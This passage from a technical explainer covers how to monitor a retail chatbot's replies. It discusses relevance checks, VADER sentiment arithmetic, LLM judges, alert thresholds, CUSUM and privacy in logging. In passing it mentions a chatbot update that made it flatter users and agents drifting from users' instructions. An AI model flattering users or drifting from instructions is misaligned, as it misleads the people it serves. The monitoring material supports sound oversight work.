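A message check can tell the two rows apart but not the two columns, and most of the failures are in the right-hand column.

A relevance check can miss an off-topic remark in a reply that also answers the question. Bedrock has a relevance filter that compares the reply with the user's question and blocks the reply if its score falls below a threshold. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 in one of the filter's two versions. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* says that the filter processes a reply in chunks, and one relevant chunk makes the whole reply count as relevant. That is sensible for judging relevance, because the customer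 still gets the answer they asked for, but it means that a reply containing both toaster instructions and a political remark would pass.

A scope check should flag a reply if any passage is off topic. A retailer could classify each sentence separately, so that five sentences about toasters can't outweigh one about a party. But each additional sentence increases the chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 6% of acceptable six-sentence replies. Some sentences, such as "That's a common question", also have no clear topic on their own.

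A judge that reads the whole exchange and lists the subjects in the reply avoids most of these difficulties. The retailer can test it by taking 100 good replies from the logs, adding an off-topic sentence to half of them and counting how many additions the judge finds. Staff should write these sentences themselves and make some subtle, since machine-written ones tend to be too easy to spot.

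## How is the tone of a reply scored, and what does the score miss?

The reply that calls a customer an idiot is on topic, so the retailer has to check tone to catch it. LangKit and LLM Guard both offer a sentiment score, but tone is broader than positive or negative wording. The score can miss condescension expressed in pleasant words, and it may rate a courteous reply as negative because it delivers bad news.

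### How VADER computes a score

Both tools use VADER, which looks up words in a list and adds up their values. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built the list for social media posts. They gathered over 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons, and paid ten people to rate each one from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 entries, dropping those with an average rating of zero and those on which the raters differed too widely. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. A word that isn't on the list counts as 0.

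The surrounding words and punctuation then adjust these values. LangKit and LLM Guard use the version of VADER in NLTK, a free Python toolkit for processing language. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, apply these main rules:

- **Negation:** if "not", "never" or a similar word comes up to three words before a listed word, the value is multiplied by -0.74. "Not good" gets about -1.41, so it counts as less negative than "good" is positive.
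- **Degree:** "very" moves the value of the next word 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little weaker if other words come in between.
- **Capitals:** a listed word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- **"But":** values before the word "but" are halved, and values after it grow by half.
- **Exclamation marks:** each one, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

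The software adds up the adjusted values to get a total, s, and converts it into a compound score between -1 and 1:

compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

WhyLabs uses the example "I like you. I love you." In the word list, "like" is rated 1.5 and "love" 3.2, and the other words don't count. The total is 4.7, so the score is 4.7 / √(4.7² + 15), or about 0.77. In "I don't like you", the word "don't" multiplies the 1.5 by -0.74, so the total is -1.11 and the score is about -0.28.

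The square root in VADER's formula is easy to overlook. In *example of nltk s vader scoring text*, Laurie asks other programmers about a sentence containing "like" (1.5) and "fun" (2.3). Laurie divided the sum of the word scores, 3.8, by 3.8² + 15 and got 0.13, but VADER divides by the square root of 3.8² + 15, which gives 0.70.

The formula doesn't divide by the number of words, so long replies tend to get extreme scores. A reply with ten words worth 1.5 each has a total of 15 and a score of 0.97. If the chatbot adds "you idiot" at the end, the total drops by 2.3, but the score only falls to 0.96. An operator looking for insults should therefore score each sentence separately and look at the lowest score.

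VADER did very well on tweets, the kind of text it was built for. Hutto and Gilbert had 20 people rate the sentiment of tweets and used the average as the correct answer. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with that average, about the same as a single rater's. In sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single rater. But tweets often express a feeling, while a shop chatbot's replies mostly give information.

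### Eight short replies

The table shows the results of applying NLTK's rules and VADER's word values to eight replies that the retailer's chatbot might give. Some are shortened versions of replies from the logs.

| Reply | Compound score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Great news! We'll send your money back." (a false promise) | 0.66 | no |
| "Help and support are available on this number." | 0.66 | yes |
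| "You have 30 days to return the kettle." | 0.00 | yes |
| "Sorry, we can't give a refund on this machine." | -0.08 | yes |
| "I'm sorry you are in pain. Please call this helpline." | -0.32 | yes |
| "Unfortunately, your return was late, so there is a fee." | -0.34 | yes |
| "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday, you idiot." | -0.51 | no |
| "No problem, I've changed the address." | -0.60 | yes |

The false promise ties for the highest score, while the honest refusal scores below zero. The late fee notice is correct and polite, but the negative word "unfortunately" lowers its score because nothing else in the sentence offsets it. The two helpline messages serve the same purpose, but their scores differ by almost a full point because one mentions pain and the other mentions help.

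The friendly phrase "No problem" scores lower than the insult because the list of negating words in NLTK's version includes "not" and "never" but leaves out "no". The software instead gives "no" a negative value of its own (-1.2) and adds it to the value of "problem" (-1.7).

According to Protect AI's *Sentiment Scanner* page, LLM Guard flags replies that score below a threshold, which is 0 in the sample code. That threshold would flag five of the eight replies, though only the insult should be flagged. The *About the Scoring* page in VADER's vaderSentiment documentation gives -0.5 as a typical cut-off for negative text, which would flag only the insult and "No problem". Any threshold that catches the insult would also flag "No problem".

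The scanner's main advantage is speed. In Protect AI's tests, it averaged 0.2 milliseconds or less on a short text, so it is hundreds of times faster than LLM Guard's relevance check.

An operator can correct some of these errors by editing the plain-text word list. The retailer might set the score for "problem" to zero, since customers and the chatbot both use the word so often. Socius' *VADER* page recommends adding word lists for the particular field. To add a word as carefully as the original researchers did, according to PyPI's *vader sentiment* page, an operator should have ten people rate it, check that they broadly agree and use their average rating.

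Editing the list can't help with a reply whose faults aren't in individual words. "As I said, it's on the website" is curt but scores 0, the same as the plain answer about the kettle. "Great that you finally read the instructions" is condescending but scores 0.62. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* describes a list that, as well as positivity, rates about 55,000 English terms from calm to excited and from weak to powerful. Such a list might help to distinguish a calm apology from a frantic one, but it still wouldn't detect the condescension in "finally".

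### Trained classifiers

Kelber's *Sentiment Analysis* divides methods for scoring sentiment into rule-based algorithms, such as VADER, and machine-learning models. The models learn from texts that people have labelled, for example as positive, neutral or negative. They can take whole phrases into account, so they can learn that "no problem" is friendly.

Hutto and Gilbert noted in 2014 that such models need many labelled examples, depend on how well those examples cover the language being scored, usually take more computing power, and make it hard to see why a text got its score. With VADER, anyone can check a score by looking up the words and redoing the sum.

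Even a perfect sentiment classifier could score the late fee notice as negative, because the notice is bad news. LangKit's toxicity classifier is closer to what the retailer needs, because it should give the insult a high score and the fee notice a low one. But it would probably also give a low score to "As I said, it's on the website", which is unfriendly but not offensive. A toxicity check is suitable as a guardrail against clear abuse, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot sounds friendly.

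Emotion classifiers give separate scores for feelings such as joy, fear and sadness. Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, used such scores to compare eight chatbots and language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They asked each one 20 questions about depression, anxiety and stress, such as whether the person needed any tests. They described the person asking in different ways, for example as a woman or a university student, and collected 2,880 answers.

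The emotion scores depended heavily on the subject. Answers about anxiety had an average fear score of 0.974, answers about depression scored 0.686 for sadness, and answers about stress scored 0.755 for optimism. The classifier was probably responding to the subject rather than to a frightened or frightening tone, since even a calm explanation of anxiety has to mention worry and panic. A warranty chatbot faces a milder version of this problem, because it can't discuss warranties without mentioning faults and damage.

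The scores also differed between models given the same questions. Mixtral's answers scored highest for disapproval, annoyance and sadness, and Llama's scored highest for optimism and joy. Describing the person differently had little effect. If the retailer switches to another model, the usual sentiment score of its chatbot's replies may change even if customers ask the same questions and the answers are just as good.

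### Judges with written criteria

A language-model judge can assess tone directly if someone describes the tone they want. The retailer's system prompt asks for a "friendly, plain" tone, which is too vague for consistent grading. A more useful instruction might be:

> Fail the reply if it insults, mocks or blames the customer, sounds impatient, or uses technical terms without explaining them. Do not fail it for containing bad news or refusing a request. Read the customer's last message before deciding.

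With these criteria, a competent judge should pass the late fee notice and fail both "As I said" and "Great that you finally read the instructions". It should also pass the false refund promise, because it is friendly and plain.

The right tone depends on what the customer wrote. "Great news! Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" is a pleasant reply to someone asking about a delivery, but a poor one to someone who needed the parcel for a funeral on Monday. VADER gives the reply the same score in both cases.

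*ConvoDrift* offers some evidence that model judges can agree with people about tone. A language model wrote its 15,727 conversations, in which a user asks for a text such as an email or a tweet and then requests five revisions, sometimes asking for a more formal or more casual version. Three people checked a sample, marking whether the user had asked for a change of tone in each request and whether the new text had become more casual, more formal or neither. Gemini 3 Flash then did the same, and the researchers compared its labels with the majority view.

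They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person agree on 90% of texts, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Gemini's kappa was 0.888 on whether the user had asked for a change of tone and 0.930 on the direction of the change. The second score matters more to the retailer because it depends on the reply as well as the request.

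Even so, the task was easier than the retailer's. The judge could compare two versions of the same text, whereas a monitor usually has to assess a reply on its own. Formal and casual are also easier to tell apart than patient and slightly impatient. Agreement among the people was only about 0.77 on either label, measured with a related statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. The retailer's staff would probably disagree at least as often about what sounds impatient.

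Judges can also have consistent biases. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, note earlier findings that judges tend to prefer longer answers and grade too generously. They treat a judge's score as a combination of what people would think and the effect of features such as length or sentiment:

judge's score = β × people's opinion + γ × feature

β and γ can be estimated from people's ratings of a small sample, then used to correct the judge's other scores. In tests with six judges on two collections of rated answers, the corrected scores agreed better with people's. Those ratings were about general quality, not tone, but the same approach could help the retailer. If the judge marks down replies with bad news more than the staff do, the retailer could use a sentiment score as the feature, and the correction would remove much of the extra penalty.

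### Positive wording is the default

A high sentiment score is weak evidence of a good tone, because language models tend to write positively anyway. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had each of eight models play people with different jobs or personalities discussing set topics in simulated chatrooms. They used VADER to compare the sentiment of about 179,000 of the models' messages with that of about 320,000 messages from two collections of conversations between people.

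The models' messages were more positive overall than people's. In the individual comparisons, the only exception was OpenAI's o3, which did not differ significantly in sentiment from one of the two collections of human messages. The two models designed for step-by-step reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people.

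Bian and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers often train models to produce answers that get high ratings, and in two widely used collections of rated answers, the preferred ones were more positive than the others. However, people may have preferred those answers for other reasons.

Part of the gap could also come from VADER, which adds up values without dividing by length. If the models wrote longer messages than the people, their scores would tend to be more extreme. The human messages also came from paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and customer service staff write differently.

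A mean score of 0.6 might just be normal for the retailer's model. A fall to 0.3 would be more informative, if the mix of questions stayed the same. The score would also miss excessive praise. A chatbot that started flattering everyone, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025, would probably score higher than before.

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) suggests that models answer negative messages more positively, but its measure has little to do with wording. Bardol wrote 52 questions, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, and sent all 156 prompts to GPT-4. Of the answers to the negative versions, 54% were neutral, 35% positive and 12% negative. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound".

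GPT-4 rated its own answers, following instructions to judge whether each took an affirmative, neutral or negative position on the question. In one negative version, the user calls it dubious to say coffee improves concentration and asks whether GPT-4 agrees. An answer that coffee does help could count as positive even if it were dry or rude. The results therefore show more about when GPT-4 contradicts a sceptical user than about its tone. The paper's table also implies 13 negative answers across all three versions, while its text gives 21.

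### Comparing replies with sample texts

A reply's similarity to the first reply in its conversation is a poor measure of tone, and its similarity to the previous reply is hardly better. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of consecutive texts from ConvoDrift, the average similarity was 0.90, even though many of the revisions were deliberate changes of tone.

That average also includes revisions that didn't change the tone, and the researchers don't report the two groups separately. But users asked for a change of tone in about 60% of all revisions. If the sample had the same mix, and every other revision had a perfect similarity of 1, the revisions that changed the tone would have averaged about 0.83. The actual figure was probably higher. A monitor that only flags sharp drops in similarity would miss most of these changes.

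Word choice changed more clearly. When users didn't ask for a new tone, about 55% of the distinct words in two consecutive texts appeared in both. When they did ask, the share fell to 37%. Counting shared words doesn't measure tone either, because a reply about a different product would also share fewer words with the previous one.

A more promising method compares each text with examples of good and bad behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, uses it to detect "persona drift" in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Persona drift means that an agent gradually stops behaving as the user asked, for example by no longer checking its work. The operator writes short anchor texts, some describing good habits and others describing mistakes. The software embeds each new text and calculates:

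drift score = average similarity to the three closest good anchors − average similarity to the three closest bad anchors

If the averages are 0.50 and 0.56, the score is -0.06. The software raises an alert when the score falls below -0.032 or when any single bad anchor is very close.

Wang tested the method on 100 invented messages, half matching good habits and half matching mistakes. With anchors in the form of general principles, such as "simplicity over cleverness", ROC-AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Rewriting the anchors as concrete actions in the first person raised it to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. Wang then wrote ten more bad anchors based on the remaining errors, and ROC-AUC on the same messages rose to 0.92. That last figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new messages, because the added anchors were based on errors in the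 test messages. Wang reports 0.83 on messages from real sessions in the paper's summary, but writes in a later section that the results of that test are still to come.

The software also compares the anchors with the user's messages, not the agent's replies, so at the retailer it would never read the insult.

The retailer could apply the formula to replies instead. A good anchor might be "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday, and I'm sorry about the wait", and its bad counterpart "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday, as I already told you". Pairing the anchors by subject should help. A reply about parcels would then be close to both, so subtracting one average from the other would remove much of the effect of the subject, and the difference should depend more on tone. This difference might be very small, so the retailer would have to test it on replies that staff have rated.

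### The customer's sentiment

LangKit calculates separate sentiment scores for the customer's message and the reply. The two scores measure different things, and averaging them would make both harder to interpret.

The messages "This kettle is horrible" and "This chatbot is horrible" both score -0.54. A run of negative messages may therefore mean that the retailer has sold a bad batch of kettles, that a delivery firm is on strike or that the chatbot is giving useless answers. Staff can narrow down the cause by grouping messages by product and subject. If only kettle buyers are unhappy, the chatbot is probably not the cause.

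The change in a customer's sentiment during a conversation seems a better measure of the chatbot's work, since most complaints about the product come at the start, but it doesn't show whether a reply was correct. A customer who hears that their washing machine doesn't qualify for a refund may become angrier even though the chatbot was right and polite. The customer who is falsely promised a refund will write a delighted thank-you message, so one of the worst replies in the retailer's logs would score among the best. The change also can't be measured for the many customers who leave without another message, either because they have what they need or because they have given up.

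Sentiment scores for customers' messages can still help staff decide which conversations to read first, but they can't serve as a safety check. "I don't want to live anymore" gets a VADER score of about -0.06, which is almost neutral. The only word in it that VADER's lexicon lists is "want", with a value of 0.3, and "don't" makes that slightly negative. If staff read the most negative messages first, they would see "This kettle is horrible" well before this one.

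### Languages other than English

VADER's word list and its lists of negating and emphasising words are in English. Most words in other languages count as 0, so a German insult such as "Sie Trottel" ("you fool") gets a neutral score. Words spelled like English ones can get the wrong score. VADER gives "Die Lieferung kommt am Dienstag" ("The delivery is coming on Tuesday") a score of -0.60 because "die", German for "the", matches the English verb. Similarly, every "no" in a Spanish reply lowers its score.

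Translated word lists avoid the worst of these mistakes. *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018) offers automatic translations of an English list into 108 languages. But a program that translates single words has no context to determine which meaning applies. For example, "like" may be a verb or a preposition, and the two usually have different translations. The data analysis program Orange includes a word-list method for several languages and a set of hand-translated emotion lists. Even a good translated list needs rules for negation and emphasis that fit the language.

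Another option is to translate the chatbot's replies into English and score the translations. This works best for sentiment, since a complaint usually remains a complaint in translation, but it can remove details that set the tone. If the retailer's German chatbot suddenly switches from the formal "Sie" to the informal "du", some customers will find it rude, but both words become "you" in English.

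A judge that can process German can score replies without the translation, and the retailer can specify in the criteria which form of address the chatbot should use. The retailer should write separate criteria for each language with the help of native speakers. To check the judge, it should also have them rate a sample of replies in their language, because English replies can't be used to test whether the judge detects a misplaced "du".

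## How are scores turned into alerts in a running service?

The retailer can now compute several scores for every reply, but they help only if someone acts on them. The retailer has to decide which replies to score, which scores should flag a reply and who reads the flagged replies. Bad decisions can make a good check useless, because staff who get too many false alarms stop reading them.

### One reply's path through the system

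Suppose a chatbot calls a customer an idiot. Its server logs the customer's message, the reply, the time and a conversation number. It should also log the versions of the model and system prompt, since staff will need them if the scores later change.

*Techniques and approaches for monitoring large language models on AWS* (AWS, 2024) describes a design for the next steps. Kinesis, a data streaming service, carries the message and the reply to small programs that run on another service, Lambda. Separate modules measure question–answer similarity, sentiment, toxicity and the share of refusals, partly using Comprehend, AWS's text analysis service. The results go to CloudWatch, which stores measurements over time and can raise an alarm when one crosses a threshold. Because the modules are separate, the retailer could replace a weak sentiment score with a language-model judge without changing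 the other modules.

A later design, AWS's *Comprehensive observability for Amazon SageMaker AI LLM inference* (2026), puts scores for relevance, safety and tone on the same dashboards as processor load and response times. Alerts go to the engineers who run the service. Engineers should hear about crashes, but they may not know whether the retailer refunds year-old washing machines, so some alerts should go to customer service instead.

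The 2026 design also includes composite scores, which can hide a low score on one measure. If the insulting reply gets 0.9 for relevance, 0.8 for safety and 0.1 for tone, its average is 0.6, the same as for a mediocre reply that gets 0.6 on all three. An alert on the tone score alone would catch the insult. The alert should also link to the logged conversation, because a reviewer can't judge the reply from its score alone.

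A judge costs more to run than a simple score, so an operator may give it only a random sample of replies. This works only for common faults. If 10 of a day's 10,000 replies are insulting and the judge gets a random tenth of them all, the sample will contain one insulting reply on average, and on about 35% of days it will contain none. It is safer to send the judge every reply that a cheaper check flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

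Some flags are far more urgent than others. When a customer writes that they no longer want to live, a trained person should see the message within minutes, even if the chatbot responded well. An off-topic reply, such as a Python script, can wait for a weekly review. If a mistake in the system prompt spoils hundreds of replies, staff need only one alert.

Evidence that such systems work is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers and tool websites. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in live production. Software mostly handles detection and alerting by itself, but people still do much of the work of setting up checks and investigating the results. The most frequently reported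 difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, was tracing a problem to its cause.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what a false alarm costs and what a correct flag is worth. If p is the probability that a message is off-topic, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × benefit of a correct flag > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which is the same as

p > cost / (cost + benefit)

Suppose a false alarm in a monitor wastes half a minute of staff time, and the retailer values catching an off-topic message as much as ten minutes of staff time. The monitor should then flag every message whose probability of being off-topic is above 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%. In a guardrail, a false alarm blocks a good answer from reaching a customer. If the retailer considers that as bad as losing ten minutes of staff time, the threshold rises to 50%.

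This rule needs real probabilities, and most scores, including cosine similarities, aren't probabilities. The GovTech cross-encoder comes closer. Chua and colleagues found that its scores were well calibrated, so roughly 80% of the messages that scored 0.8 really were off-topic. But half of all the messages in their test were off-topic. In a service where only 1% are, the same score means much less:

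real odds = odds implied by the score × (off-topic messages / on-topic messages)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1. If one message in 100 is off-topic, the real odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1%.

To flag messages at real probabilities of 5% and 50%, the retailer would need thresholds of about 0.83 and 0.99. GovTech's typical thresholds of 0.4 to 0.6 are much lower. The difference matters less if the classifier gives nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1. The calculation assumes that the retailer's messages resemble the ones GPT-4o wrote for the test, so its results are only a starting point.

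Chua and colleagues say that organisations often adjust the threshold in pilot tests with real users. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a threshold on data from a later period than the data used to choose it. For example, a retailer that picks its threshold using October's messages should test it on November's before relying on it. A service can also set the threshold according to how many flagged messages its staff have time to read. If they can read 50 a day, the threshold should be the score that about 50 messages a day exceed.

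### When failures are rare

A check's precision falls as failures become rarer, and the GovTech results show by how much it can fall. In that test, cosine similarity to the system prompt had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.42. For every 100 off-topic messages, it therefore raised 42 correct flags and about 1.3 false alarms (42 × 0.03 / 0.97). With equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages, that is a false positive rate of about 1.3%.

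Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are off-topic, and the check performs as it did in the test.

| | Off-topic | On-topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 | about 1,290 | about 1,710 |
| Not flagged | 580 | about 97,710 | about 98,290 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About a quarter of the flags are correct. Because the published precision is rounded, the number of false alarms could be between about 1,070 and 1,510. At half a minute each, reading all the flagged messages would take about 14 hours, and staff would still miss more than half of the off-topic messages.

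GovTech's trained cross-encoder, with precision and recall of 0.99, would catch 990 of the 1,000 off-topic messages. But it would also raise about 990 false alarms, so half of its flags would be wrong.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the same study, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of about 5%. If it rechecked the 1,710 messages that cosine similarity had flagged and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, about 416 correct flags and 67 false alarms would remain. In practice, a check is more likely to misclassify a message that another check has misclassified, so the improvement would probably be smaller. The second check also can't catch the 580 messages that the first one missed, because it runs only on flagged messages.

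### Why the average hides an insult

Dashboards often show a daily average, which is a poor way to look for rare failures. Suppose the retailer's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, and their sentiment scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 0.4. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the daily average, its typical random variation, is

0.4 / √10,000 = 0.004

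Suppose a fault makes one reply in 1,000 abusive, and each abusive reply scores -0.9 instead of the usual 0.6. The average score then falls by 0.0015 (1.5 ÷ 1,000), which is less than half of its ordinary random variation. Even if nothing else changed, the retailer would need about four weeks of data before the drop reached twice the standard error, and by then about 280 customers would have received an abusive reply.

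Counting very low scores works much better. Suppose two replies score below -0.8 on a normal day, and the fault adds ten more. If very low scores occur independently at an average of two a day, chance alone would produce 12 or more in a day only about once in 2,000 years. The 1st percentile, the score that 1% of replies fall below, is less useful. With 10,000 replies, it is roughly the 100th-lowest score, so ten new insults would hardly change it.

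The count only helps if insults really do get low scores, so with VADER the retailer should count replies by their worst sentence.

Averages are better for detecting changes that affect most replies. If a new model makes every reply slightly colder, lowering each score by 0.05, the average falls by more than 12 standard errors on the first day, although no single reply looks unusual.

### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

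Some faults are too small to stand out on any one day but persist for weeks. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects them by adding up each day's excess over the normal level. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the measurement on day t, m is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total, S, starts at 0 and can't go below it, so a good week can't offset a later problem. The software raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

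Suppose the retailer's monitor normally flags 20 replies a day as off-topic, and the staff want to detect a rise to about 26. A common choice for k is half the increase, here 3, so each day adds the number of flags minus 23. They set h at 18.

| Day | Replies flagged | Flagged minus 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | -2 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | -5 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 27 | 4 | 5 |
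| 5 | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 28 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 26 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 29 | 6 | 21 |

The alarm goes off on day 8, although none of the daily numbers is worrying by itself. A simpler rule that raised an alarm on any day with more than 33 flags would not have gone off.

If flags occur independently, CUSUM with these settings takes about a week on average to detect a rise from 20 to 26 flags a day, and it raises a false alarm roughly once every two years. The simpler rule takes about 13 days and raises a false alarm about once a year. CUSUM also reacts immediately to a large jump, since a day with 45 flags adds 22 to the total. The retailer should also watch for falls by keeping a second total of shortfalls. If flags drop from 20 a day to 0, the scoring software has probably broken.

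Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should use methods of this kind to monitor deployed language models. Xie describes them with a general formula:

τ = the first time t at which W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b

Z_1 to Z_t are the scores so far, W_t combines them into one number, and b is the alarm threshold. In CUSUM, W_t is the running total. Raising b makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes.

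Xie's article is a proposal without experiments, but it covers a problem missing from the calculations above. A chatbot's replies aren't independent, because users react to earlier replies, and one angry conversation can produce ten flags. False alarms will therefore be more frequent than a simple calculation would give. Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged replies would help. The retailer can also run the rule on several months of old logs to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

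CUSUM detects changes, so it can't find a fault that was there from the start. If the chatbot has written Python scripts since its first day, the flags for those scripts are already included in the normal 20.

### When the baseline moves

A change in what users ask about can trigger an alarm even when the replies are no worse. Suppose a chatbot's replies average a sentiment score of 0.6 on orders and 0.1 on warranties. If 80% of the replies are about orders and the rest are about warranties, the overall average is 0.50. After a bad batch of kettles, the share of warranty replies rises from 20% to 40%, and the average falls by 25 standard errors to 0.40, although the chatbot answers each kind of question as before. Keeping a separate baseline for each subject would prevent this false alarm.

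Changes to the system prompt can make a model perform much worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small models with several versions of a prompt. On a task that required answering from supplied documents and citing them correctly, Qwen 2.5 passed 26 of 30 test cases with the original prompt but only 9 after Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's prompt. The test was small, and the other model and tasks responded differently, but the result is a good reason to test even changes that look harmless.

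Commey recommends keeping a fixed set of 50 to 200 test questions and running it after every change. If the same checks also run on live replies, a growing gap between the two sets of results suggests a problem that the test questions don't cover. The model's supplier may also update it without announcing a new version, so the retailer can run the test questions every night to catch such updates.

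When the retailer deliberately changes its model, the old baseline no longer applies. Before collecting two weeks of new scores to replace it, staff should compare a random sample of replies from before and after the change. Otherwise, if the new model is worse, its faults become part of the new baseline. Xie similarly says that an operator may need to suspend guarantees based on the old data and rebuild them. An operator can also respond to an alarm by switching to a fallback, starting an audit or suspending a feature.

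### What people still have to read

None of these methods shows whether the flagged replies are bad. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring relies heavily on proxies, which are measurements used in place of what the operator wants to know. Live services use them because correct labels arrive late or not at all. A proxy can change when customers are no worse off, or stay stable while replies are poor. A judge's verdict is also a proxy, since it only estimates what users or experts would say.

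Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a sample of unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, but staff can learn little about rare failures from a small sample. In the cosine example, 580 of about 98,290 unflagged messages were off-topic. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than two of them on average, and about one in six such samples would contain none. If staff found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 1% of unflagged messages were off-topic, which could still mean nearly 1,000 missed messages.

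A small number of human labels is more useful in combination with a judge's labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to correct the judge's bias. In its simplest form, their estimate is

failure rate = judge's rate on unread replies + (people's rate − judge's rate) on replies that people have read

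Suppose the judge fails 8% of 1,500 replies that nobody has read. Staff read another 100, chosen at random, and fail 6 of them, while the judge fails 9 of the same 100. The judge seems too strict by three percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 8% − 3% = 5%. The full method also weights the judge by how well its earlier labels matched people's.

The software then calculates a cautious lower limit for the failure rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when that limit exceeds a cautious estimate of the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The operator also chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, which was 25% in most of the experiments. That maximum holds even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge delays the alarm. It holds only if the replies that people label are chosen at random, so the retailer can't use only the flagged ones.

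In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, they had one question with a correct label and 15 without. From step 200 they added questions that the model couldn't answer, and its failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Monitoring with both labelled and unlabelled questions raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the labelled questions alone. It therefore needed about 30 fewer human labels, a modest benefit. The choice of model to judge the answers mattered more. Average alarm times ranged from step 450 with GPT-4.1 to step 509 with a much smaller model.

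The method tracks the average failure rate since the start, so it reacts slowly when a service has been running for a long time. If the retailer's chatbot fails 5% of the time for 300 days and then 15% of the time, the overall average takes another 75 days to pass 7%. Restarting the calculation every month would make the method react faster, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

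### Keeping customers' messages private

Monitoring requires logs, and the retailer's logs contain names, addresses and sometimes far more sensitive information, such as the message from the customer in distress. If the retailer uses another company's judge model, it also sends these messages outside its own systems.

Operators can limit what they keep. AWS's *Model Invocations* explains that operators using Amazon Bedrock must turn on a separate logging feature to see the text of messages and replies, and can mask sensitive data in the logs. AWS's *Empower your generative AI application with a comprehensive custom observability solution* (2024) describes a design that includes selective logging. The retailer could remove names and addresses before staff read a conversation, then delete the text after a few weeks and keep only the scores. Without the text, it couldn't rescore old replies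 with a better check, so it might keep a small labelled sample with the personal details removed.

In a Microsoft system for its office software, privacy rules prevent developers from reading most users' requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model labels each request inside the protected system, and only the labels leave it. There are 21 kinds of label, including the request's purpose, formality, sentiment, emotion and urgency. The model assigns 17 of them, and simple software measures the other four, such as length and language.

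The developers use daily totals of these labels to check whether their test questions still resemble real use. For each kind of label, they measure the distance between the two distributions and compare it with the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's percentages among the categories:

alignment = 1 − (actual distance / average distance after shuffling)

If the actual distance is 0.1 and the average after shuffling is 0.4, the alignment is 0.75. A perfect match gets 1, and negative results count as 0. The overall score is an average that gives less weight to labels that largely repeat information from others.

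An older, hand-made set of test requests for Excel documents had an overall alignment of 0.284, while a synthetic set built to match the label totals reached 0.917. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge gave the software an average of 4.29 for accuracy on the older set but 3.71 on the synthetic set. The retailer's fixed test questions could become outdated in the same way and make its chatbot look better than it is.

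These labels mainly describe what users ask for, so the retailer can use them to detect a change in its customers but not an insult from its chatbot. The model is also weak on rare emotions. In Microsoft's tests, it often labelled curiosity and uncertainty as neutral, so the retailer shouldn't rely on its emotion labels to find a customer in distress.

#### Do the EU's emotion-recognition rules apply?

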